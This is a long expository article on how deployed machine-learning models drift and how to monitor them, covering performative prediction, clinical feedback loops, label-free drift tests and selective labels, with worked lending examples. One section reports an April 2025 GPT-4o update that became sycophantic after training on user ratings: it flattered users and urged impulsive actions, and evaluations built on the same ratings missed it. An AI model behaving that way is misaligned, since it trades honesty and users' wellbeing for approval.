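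Some frozen models stay accurate for years. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained a model on Scottish health records up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of five later dates, the last in May 2017. The health service had to recalculate patients' scores from fresh inputs as they went out of date, but it could keep using the same weights. Few developers of medical AI commit to checking whether their models stay accurate. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

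### When the model's decisions change the data

A model can also cause the shift. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that the applicant is likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

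Standard theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution D, whatever model the bank uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with weights θ. They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if no other weights would do better on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model.

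They illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a lender that scores applicants by S alone. Suppose that on neutral terms 70% of app users and 30% of other applicants would repay. A model fitted to such records gives them scores of 70% and 30%. The lender then offers cheaper loans to people with high scores and dearer ones to people with low scores. Suppose that each point by which a score differs from 50% moves the real repayment rate by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The scores are 20 points from the middle, so the real rates move by 5 points, to 75% and 25%. The gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50 while the weights stood still. If the lender keeps retraining on the latest repayments, the gap grows further:

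| Model | Scores (app users / others) | Repayment under that model |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 70% / 30% | 75% / 25% |
| Retrained once | 75% / 25% | 76.3% / 23.7% |
| Retrained twice | 76.3% / 23.7% | 76.6% / 23.4% |
| Stable point | 76.7% / 23.3% | 76.7% / 23.3% |

At the stable point every score is right on average, so a check against repayments finds no error and does not reveal that the lender's own pricing produced a quarter of the gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. In this example, feedback amplifies an existing correlation but cannot create one. If the two groups had been equally likely to repay on neutral terms, the stable gap would be zero.

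A stable model doesn't always have the smallest error either. If the lender gave scores of 90% and 10%, the real rates would be 80% and 20%, so every score would be off by ten points. But the mean squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because the more extreme loan terms would make borrowers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A lender that looked only at the error would count the change as an improvement.

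Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if small changes in the weights cause only small enough changes in the data, and if the error function meets two technical conditions (smoothness and strong convexity). Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that point by a fixed factor below one, which is a quarter in the lender's case. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that update a model as data arrive will reach stability however the data respond to the model. This makes stable points easier to reach, but they may still be bad for borrowers.

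### Medical scores that alter the outcomes used to judge them

Some predictions, like the lender's, help cause the outcome they predict, and others prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each: a mortality score that leads doctors to give a patient supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, and a readmission score that prompts a follow-up visit, which keeps the patient out of hospital.

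Scotland's health service has faced the second problem. Since 2012–13 it has calculated a score called SPARRA version 3 each month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to find patients at risk of an emergency admission. Liley and colleagues built version 4 from records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3. Suppose a certain illness raises the version 3 score, and doctors follow up patients who have it more closely. Fewer of them then have emergencies, so the illness looks harmless in the new training data. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, it would give these patients low scores, and doctors might withdraw the care that had been protecting them. Liley and colleagues describe this as a potential hazard and do not measure its size. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly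 reduces accuracy.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling loop. A model predicts 9% survival for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining on their outcomes, the model predicts 0% survival. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's records will contain no evidence that it could have saved these patients.

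A harmful model can look better when its accuracy is checked after release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, then decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the people who benefit most. Without treatment, they die sooner, which fits the model's prediction.

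Suppose, for example, that the two kinds of tumour are equally common and that, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survive six months. If patients with fast tumours then go untreated, their survival drops to 20%. Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups it separates has doubled.

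Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a model with one yes-or-no feature. If a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps both groups, and the hospital now withholds it from the group with the worse forecast, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The AUC can also fall because patients are doing better. If doctors start treating high-risk patients who previously got nothing, and the treatment works, fewer of the predicted deaths happen and the model looks worse. The researchers also show that a model whose predicted probabilities match the real rates both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

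Using a model can also degrade the data used to retrain it or to build other models. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, after one round of retraining on data that its own use had altered. A death model built from records collected after the hospital deployed a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. The team running that death model could have kept perfect records of its own system and still not known the cause. These losses depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond to alerts, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of what is typical.

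### When developers retrain on live signals: GPT-4o in April 2025

The models behind the scores above get feedback from what happens to borrowers and patients. A chatbot's developer can also train it directly on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model is trained. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is useful. But users also tend to favour answers that agree with them, so a model can get better ratings by agreeing with them.

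The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI did not isolate one cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to "too much" focus on short-term feedback.

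The update passed most of its checks before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model on stored test questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare a new version given to a small share of users with the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update.

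The A/B tests could hardly have settled the matter. OpenAI says these tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other figures, and the same ratings had helped train the model. If agreeable answers earn undeserved approval in training, they also earn it in the tests, so the tests repeat the error. The lender's held-out records have a similar limitation, because they share every quirk of its training data.

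The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It does not say which signal was decisive. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), which removed much of the harm. A full return to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a quick reversal came after very wide exposure.

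### When a language model follows patterns in its context

The change to the system prompt altered GPT-4o's behavior without changing its weights. A language model computes its answer from everything in its context, which is all the text it receives at once. The context can include standing instructions, earlier messages, notes saved from past conversations, documents retrieved by a search, and results from tools. Training has fitted the weights to continue text in keeping with what came before, so the model often continues a pattern that appears in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the effect ends when the text is removed from the context.

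Suppose the lender uses a language model to draft decisions, and its software retrieves six similar past cases for each new application. If all the approved cases in one batch come from the partner's app and none of the refused ones do, the model may treat the app as a reason to approve. With six different cases, it might ignore the app. The lender could test the model without retrieved cases and find no reliance on S, but its live decisions could still depend on S.

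Context can also bring out a tendency a model learned in training, as the routine opening instruction did in the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues.

Memory makes the context different for every user and lets it change over time. If an assistant saves a summary of each conversation and reads it back later, its earlier answers become part of its input, and a slight bias in one conversation can carry over into the next. There is little evidence from live systems. OpenAI found that user memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. Rao and colleagues list capturing feedback loops between people and AI systems among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

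### New correlations and old ones newly exposed

When a model starts to fail, the cause may be a weakness it had all along, even if its operators blame a change in the world. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes one such case. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion, a correlation that was present from the start and that a better-designed test exposed.

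To tell the two apart, an engineer can compare new cases with old ones of the same kind. If app users with a given income and debt now repay less often than similar app users used to, the correlation itself has changed. The other possibility is that each kind of applicant repays as before, but more of the applicants are now reliable borrowers from outside the app, whom the model wrongly refuses. In that case, the model's reliance on S was always a fault, and the new mix of applicants has made it costly.

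Some cases don't fit either description neatly because only part of the relationship is new. In the pneumonia example, the chance that a coughing patient has the disease changed after release, although pneumonia patients are as likely to cough as before. With the retrieved loan cases, the model learned to follow precedent during training, but the precedent it retrieves is new.

The distinction matters because it determines which checks could find the problem:

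| What has changed | Could a test before release find it? | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| More cases of a kind the model always handled badly | Yes, if someone tries that kind of case | Live inputs to compare with the training data |
| How outcomes depend on inputs | No | Recent outcomes, since some of these changes leave no trace in inputs and outputs |
| Outcomes, because people act on the scores | Only by simulating how people will respond | Outcomes and a record of what people did about each score |
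| The weights, after retraining | Yes, for each new version | Old and new versions run on the same inputs |
| The context of a language model | Only for the contexts someone tries | The full context of each decision |

Inspecting a frozen model's weights or activations can reveal that it relies on S, and that finding holds as long as the weights don't change. But if app users become worse borrowers, the same loan application still produces the same activations, so inspecting them can't reveal the change.

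Detecting feedback from the model's own decisions requires a record of actions, which many teams lack. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, teams in four of the seven sessions tracked summary figures on the actions that followed from predictions, and only one recorded which version of the decision policy was in force. Without these records, a team may notice that outcomes have changed but be unable to tell whether its own decisions changed them.

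The most direct remedy is to make some decisions without the model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or wards to use a model or not, so that researchers can compare patient outcomes in the two groups. Such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical. They can also take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model needs testing again.

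## What inputs and outputs can show before outcomes are known

A lender learns whether a loan was a good decision long after making it. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud detection. Until then, the lender can check the model using only the applications and the model's scores, which is called label-free monitoring.

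### Drift tests

Most label-free monitors are drift tests, which compare live data with a reference sample such as the training data. A common one in lending is the population stability index (PSI). To compute it for one field, an engineer sorts the values into bins and finds the share of cases in each bin, both in the reference sample (r) and in the live data (l). The index is the sum over all bins of

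(l − r) × ln(l / r).

Each term is zero if the two shares match and positive if they don't.

Suppose half of past applicants came through the partner's app and the share is now 60%. The PSI for S is 0.1 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4 / 0.5), or about 0.04. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift, a threshold Solozobov describes as an industry heuristic. The share of app users would have to reach about 72% to exceed it.

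The same formula works on the model's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, also popular, measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

Drift tests catch large disruptions. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a monitor that compared 30-day windows of medical images with earlier ones, using an alarm threshold fixed in advance. The researchers treated the date of a state-of-emergency declaration as the start of a change in the images. The monitor missed 27 of the 479 windows after that date, but none of the 449 windows counted from 30 days later. This delay is to be expected, because the first windows still contained many images from before the change.

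### Alarms without harm

Drift tests also raise many alarms that don't matter, some of them by chance. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) counted false alarms over 30 days of continuous monitoring. With batches of fewer than 200 cases, PSI raised a false alarm almost every day, because the index isn't adjusted for sample size. With 50 applicants sorted into ten bins, PSI will average about 0.2 even when nothing has changed.

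Repeated testing adds to the problem. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days, if the days are independent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. In the same study, the correction greatly reduced false alarms from the KS test and two others, but those three tests then missed more real shifts.

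Large samples create the opposite problem, because a significance test can detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the results was operationally meaningful.

Even a large, real shift may do no harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model in a hospital that starts to treat more young adults. The training data included plenty of young adults, and their risk is low and easy to predict. A drift test would raise an alarm even though the model might be more accurate than before.

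### A change that leaves inputs and outputs the same

A drift test can also miss a harmful change completely, and making the test more sensitive may not help. Let T be any number that a monitor computes from a batch of inputs and outputs. The model computes its outputs from the inputs X, so T depends only on X, apart from any random numbers that the model or monitor draws, and P(X) determines T's distribution. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, T's distribution also stays the same, and an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had changed. This is true even if T is computed by a large neural network from the whole log.

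In a simple example, a loan model approves applicants with S and refuses everyone else. Half of the applicants have S. At first, 90% of those with S would repay, compared with 10% of those without, so the model is right 90% of the time. The table compares two later changes. In both, 10% of applicants without S would still repay.

| Situation | Share with S | Repayment among those with S | PSI for S | Accuracy |
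|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| More people use the app | 80% | 90% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| App users become worse borrowers | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0.75 |

When more people use the app, the PSI rises to twice the usual alarm level even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. When app users become worse borrowers, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, but the applications, scores and approval rate look the same as before. The log also can't show how large the drop is, because it would look the same if every app user defaulted, which would cut accuracy to 0.45, or if every one repaid, which would raise it to 0.95.

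P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. A recession that makes people default may also change who applies, or add late payments to their credit histories. A drift test can then raise an alarm, but it is detecting the change in inputs, so the size of the PSI is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model has lost.

### Why an estimate of accuracy needs an assumption

The same obstacle applies to methods that try to estimate accuracy directly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues consider an engineer who knows exactly how often each input occurred with each outcome in the old data and how common each input is in the live data, but has no live outcomes. Their Proposition 1 states that she can determine the live accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if her assumptions leave just one possible P(Y|X), the probability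 of each outcome given the input, for the live data.

If only one version of P(Y|X) fits everything the engineer knows, she can calculate how often the classifier is wrong on each kind of input and take the average. If two versions, A and B, both fit but differ on some inputs, she can't determine the accuracy of every classifier. For example, a classifier could predict default wherever repayment is more likely under A than under B, and repayment wherever it is less likely. On every input where the versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under A than under B, so its accuracy has two possible values and she can't tell which is right. For some other classifier the differences might cancel out, but she would need a reason to believe that they do.

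It follows (their Corollary 1) that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. For a numerical example, suppose that 90% of past applicants with S repaid and 30% of those without S did, and that half of all applicants had S. A model that approved only those with S was right 80% of the time. Now the share with S rises to 62.5%. Two standard assumptions give different answers:

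- **Covariate shift.** Applicants of each kind repay as often as before, so accuracy is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.7 = 82.5%.
- **Label shift.** The lender is attracting more people who will repay. In the old data, 75% of those who repaid had S, as did 12.5% of those who defaulted. If these figures still hold, 80% of the new applicants will repay, and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 77.5%.

The model has either improved or got worse, and the live applications fit both stories equally well.

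Garg and colleagues make the same point in their Example 1, using two overlapping bell curves. The two answers can coincide, as they do for the earlier loan model with repayment rates of 90% and 10%, so their claim that the answers differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. Their derivation contains a sign error. The corollary still holds because it requires only one case in which the answers differ.

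An engineer who is willing to assume covariate shift can estimate current accuracy with importance weighting. She takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In the example, each old applicant with S counts 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25 times and each of the others 0.75 times, and the weighted accuracy is 82.5%. The method can't estimate accuracy for kinds of applicant who never appeared in the old records.

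*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged P(Y|X) as the common assumption of performance estimation methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which covers image classifiers, also assumes covariate shift. An unchanged P(Y|X) is a better assumption for photographs than for loan records, where concept drift is more common.

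### A test on 1.37 million loans

Solozobov tested his own monitoring toolkit on 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. He fitted a simple model to the loans from 2008 and monitored each year from 2009 to 2018. The toolkit calculated the PSI of the scores and of the input fields. It also measured the model's confidence in two ways, using a KS comparison with 2008 and the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when they are near 50%.

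He ran the toolkit on the original data and on three altered versions. For covariate shift, he added random noise to three financial fields, including income, and left the outcomes alone. For mixed drift, he added the same noise and also reversed the outcomes of 2% to 20% of loans, depending on the year. For pure concept drift, he left the inputs alone and reversed the outcomes of 3% to 25% of loans. These are the results for 2013:

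| Version of the data | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Entropy | KS for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Covariate shift | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Mixed drift | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Pure concept drift | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

The noise raised the PSI of the inputs by 1.84 and the PSI of the scores by 0.92 in the most affected years. Reversing outcomes changed none of the measures in any year, whether or not Solozobov had also added noise. He found the same pattern in a companion study on detecting fraud in 590,540 online shopping records.

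The zeros follow from the design, because he altered a column that the monitors never read. He presents them as a check that no information about outcomes leaked into the measurements. The experiment can't show how often real concept drift occurs without any change in the inputs, which a lender would want to know.

The results on the original data are more relevant to everyday use. Even without added noise, the toolkit rated the drift "critical" in every year from 2011, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. Adding noise would not have changed the rating in any year, so someone who watched only the rating would have missed the noise. None of the study's metrics measures the model's accuracy, so it is unclear in how many of the critical years the drift was harmful. Solozobov calls the design a stress test, and a lender that refitted its model regularly would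 probably see fewer alarms.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Classifiers usually attach a probability to each prediction, which an engineer can use to estimate accuracy. The simplest estimator, average confidence, is the mean of these probabilities. If a model is 85% confident on average, the engineer expects it to be right 85% of the time. This works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the live data, but neural networks are often badly calibrated on data unlike their training data.

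Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need the probabilities to be accurate:

1. Run the model on old cases that were not used to train it and whose outcomes are known, and record its confidence in each prediction.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the share of wrong predictions. If the model got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the threshold goes just above the 100 least confident predictions.
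3. Run the model on live cases and count the share below the same threshold. If 180 of 1,000 fall below it, the estimated error is 18% and the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The 100 cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong, because some predictions below it are right and some above it are wrong. Step 2 sets the threshold so that these two groups are the same size. The estimate stays accurate if they are also the same size in the live data.

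Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image and text datasets, and it was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On ordinary variations of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best version was off by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Every method did worse on subpopulations that were missing from the training data, as when a model has learned to recognise dogs from some breeds and then meets others. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, on four datasets built to test this:

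| Dataset | Average confidence, familiar groups | Average confidence, novel groups | ATC, familiar groups | ATC, novel groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

An 18-point error is too large for most practical purposes. If the true accuracy were 70%, the estimate could easily be 88%. The data from familiar groups also included changes such as blur and noise, so the comparison isolates the effect of new groups fairly well.

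*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a newer estimator that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference. Most of its estimated error rates were within 0.1 of the true rates, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the mix of the radar detector's predictions.

ATC also works on the toy problem from Nagarajan and colleagues, in which spare income x fully determines repayment and S only correlates with it. Suppose the model's score is 0.8x + 0.6S, and that x is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 among people who will repay. A reliable borrower from outside the app scores 0.8x − 0.6, so the model wrongly refuses her if x is below 0.75, as it is for a quarter of such borrowers. The model also wrongly approves a quarter of app users who will default. It makes no mistakes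 about people whose S matches their outcome.

The model is more confident the further a score is from zero. Scores are at least 1 away from zero for people whose S matches their outcome and at most 0.6 away for the exceptions, so the least confident predictions are all for exceptions. A threshold at a distance of 0.1 catches a quarter of the exceptions, and the model gets the same share of exceptions wrong. If exceptions make up 10% of applicants, the true and estimated errors are both 2.5%. If the correlation weakens and exceptions become 40% of applicants, both rise to 10%.

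This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Because x determines the outcome, when S becomes less correlated with repayment, the inputs include more applicants whose spare income and S predict opposite outcomes. The model that uses only S has no second field to compare it with.

A different shift biases the estimate. Suppose x now runs only from 0.5 to 0.8 among people who will repay, with the same narrowing among those who will default. The model gets 83% of the exceptions wrong, but only 58% of the exceptions fall below the threshold. If exceptions make up 40% of applicants, the true error is 33% and ATC estimates 23%. The narrower range has removed most of the correct low-confidence predictions that used to offset the high-confidence mistakes. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate accuracy in this way in their version of the problem. P(Y|X) hasn't changed here, so an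 engineer who has ruled out concept drift can still get a wrong estimate from ATC.

### Disagreement among models

Different models can fit the old data equally well, and an engineer can also learn something from where they disagree. They will usually agree on inputs for which the training data settle the answer, and are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a monitor called D3M:

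1. **Train.** Engineers fit a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single score. The average gives the model's ordinary prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw many small batches from held-out inputs. For each batch, they sample alternative sets of predictions from the ranges and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions.
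3. **Deploy.** They repeat the calculation on a batch of live inputs. If the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the calibration batches, the monitor raises an alarm.

The live monitor doesn't need the original training data, which matters to hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device.

D3M's detection rates varied widely. On images of lymph nodes from a different hospital, where the model's accuracy was known to fall, D3M detected the drop 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% of the time from 50. For a heart disease model, the rates were 38% with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The 69% rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated runs, so a hospital couldn't rely on one small batch.

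Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M raises alarms for harmless shifts. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with more and more people from other age groups. Performance clearly dropped, and D3M and all the comparison methods detected the shift.

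The proof that disagreement tracks accuracy assumes that the rule connecting inputs to outcomes stays the same after release. If app users become worse borrowers, that assumption is false. Every plausible model fitted to the old loans will still approve app users, so the models' predictions will still agree while accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

D3M can also fail when the rule stays the same. If the alternative models disagree with the main one at least as much on familiar data as on live data, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is only of the same order as the chance of a false alarm, and collecting more cases doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues recommend starting with a more accurate model, which limits how much the alternative models can disagree with it on familiar data.

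### Tests aimed at harmful shifts

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict a deployed model's errors from its inputs. This can be easier than the original task if the deployed model does badly on groups that are easy to recognise. The second model can misjudge the size of individual errors as long as it can usually tell large errors from small ones.

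The method uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off above which most cases actually have large errors. After release, the monitor tracks the share of live cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has clearly increased. Its margin of error allows for continuous checking, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole period of use rather than to each day.

One experiment tested a monitor on an image classifier that performed poorly on blond men because of a spurious correlation. The classifier first received a stream of ordinary photographs, and then many more photographs of blond men were added. The second model's error estimates explained only 35% of the variation in the true errors, but the monitor's results stayed close to those of a version that used the true errors. A label-free monitor can therefore catch a shortcut that causes more errors when the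 mix of cases changes, provided the old labelled data include enough of the affected group.

In a larger set of artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on 2014 census data, one for each US state and Puerto Rico, and tested each model on the other places over five years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

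The guarantee assumes that, averaged over time, cases flagged by mistake are no more common in live use than in the old data. It protects against false alarms but not against missed problems. When app users start to default, the second model still receives the same inputs and flags the same share of applicants, so the assumption holds and the monitor raises no alarm.

Prinster and colleagues address unnecessary alarms differently. Their method, WATCH, ranks each new case against past ones by how badly the model predicted its outcome, and tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets on the ranks. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. An alarm at that level is therefore strong evidence of a shift.

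WATCH also gives past cases new weights when the mix of inputs changes, much as importance weighting does, so that a mild covariate shift doesn't trigger an alarm. A companion test looks only at the inputs. Together, the two tests suggest what has happened:

| Inputs-only test | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild covariate shift that the new weights account for |
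| Detects a change | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| No change | Alarm | Concept drift |

Only the companion test works without labels. The main test needs the true outcome of every case, so a lender could not use it until loans had matured. Where outcomes arrive quickly, it can detect changes quickly. On medical spending data, it detected concept drift after an average of 116 cases, while a method that tracked prediction failures directly needed 537. An alarm from the main test could mean that P(Y|X) has changed or that the new weights are inaccurate, because Prinster and colleagues test both assumptions at once.

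Tests of this kind can miss some shifts even when every outcome is known. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs changes that leave the distribution of the ranked scores unchanged. Suppose people with $1,000 more income spend $200 more on medical care, on average. If average income rises by $5,000 and average spending by $1,000, the new cases still fit the same line, so the prediction errors look the same as before. The model's predictions are as accurate as they were, so no accuracy alarm is needed, and an ordinary drift test on income would detect the change.

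## What outcomes reveal and which outcomes never arrive

If app users become worse borrowers, label-free monitors may miss the change, but repayments will show it. Suppose a lender handles 5,000 applications a week and approves the half that come with S. At release, 90% of these borrowers repay, so about 2,250 of each week's 2,500 loans are repaid, give or take 15 by chance. If only 60% repay, the number drops to 1,500. The lender will know the model is failing once one week's loans reach the end of their terms.

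Monitoring has to use the right metric. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of default for half of the borrowers and 20% for the other half, and a recession doubles the real rates to 10% and 40%. Every predicted risk is now half the true one, but the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, rises from 0.67 to 0.70. Checking calibration, by comparing predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal the error. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a paper on AI in health economics, cites a study of four deployed clinical AI systems whose calibration degraded earlier and more consistently than their ability to rank patients.

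Even the right calculation depends on the outcomes used. Outcomes arrive late, they exist for only some decisions, and the decision itself can change them. An overall average can also hide the outcomes of a small group.

### Waiting for loans to mature

Labels can take up to six months for fraud and up to three years for consumer credit, because a payment counts as fraudulent only once a dispute or an investigation ends, and a loan counts as repaid only once it matures. Solozobov notes that reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. If repayment among app users falls from 90% to 60%, the lender makes 750 more bad loans every week, or 39,000 in the year before the first one-year loan matures.

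The lender can learn something sooner, because some borrowers stop paying within months. But a default can show up in month three, whereas nobody can be sure that a two-year loan will be repaid until month 24, so early accuracy calculated only on finished cases would look terrible. Lenders therefore compare loans of the same age. Suppose a quarter of all defaults normally appear within six months. By that age, 2.5% of app users' loans would usually have defaulted, but after the change 10% would have. Chance moves this figure by only about 0.3 percentage points for a week's loans, so the lender would notice the increase after six months. This works only if defaults keep their usual timing. If struggling borrowers now hold out longer before they miss a payment, the new loans will look better than they are.

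### Refused applicants have no repayment record

Waiting doesn't help with people who never got a loan. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe selective labels as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of certain cases. For the loan model, those cases are the half of applicants without S. At release, 10% of them would have repaid. Suppose that rises to 60%, perhaps because a large local employer has started hiring:

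| Situation | Repayment among approved applicants | Repayment refused applicants would manage | Repayment the lender records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Refused applicants become better borrowers | 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.65 |

The model is still correct for 90% of the people it approves, but now for only 40% of those it refuses, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. It turns away 1,500 reliable borrowers a week instead of 250. The applications, the scores and every recorded repayment look the same as before. The lender's records are consistent with any accuracy from 0.45 (if all the refused applicants would have repaid) to 0.95 (if none would).

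*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the problem from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and social media moderation. A hospital that tests only the patients a model flags will not find out which of the others were ill.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that a model's average error cannot be determined in this situation without further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for certain measures of error, and exact values under two assumptions:

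- **Conditional missingness at random.** Among applicants with the same recorded features, those who were refused would have repaid as often as those who were approved. This fails if a loan officer meets the applicants and approves the ones who seem trustworthy, because the officer is using information that the records lack.
- **Strict overlap.** Every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. This fails completely for a lender that follows the model to the letter, because nobody without S ever gets a loan.

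De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections for selection bias, such as importance weighting, often don't work here even without hidden information, partly because of the second failure.

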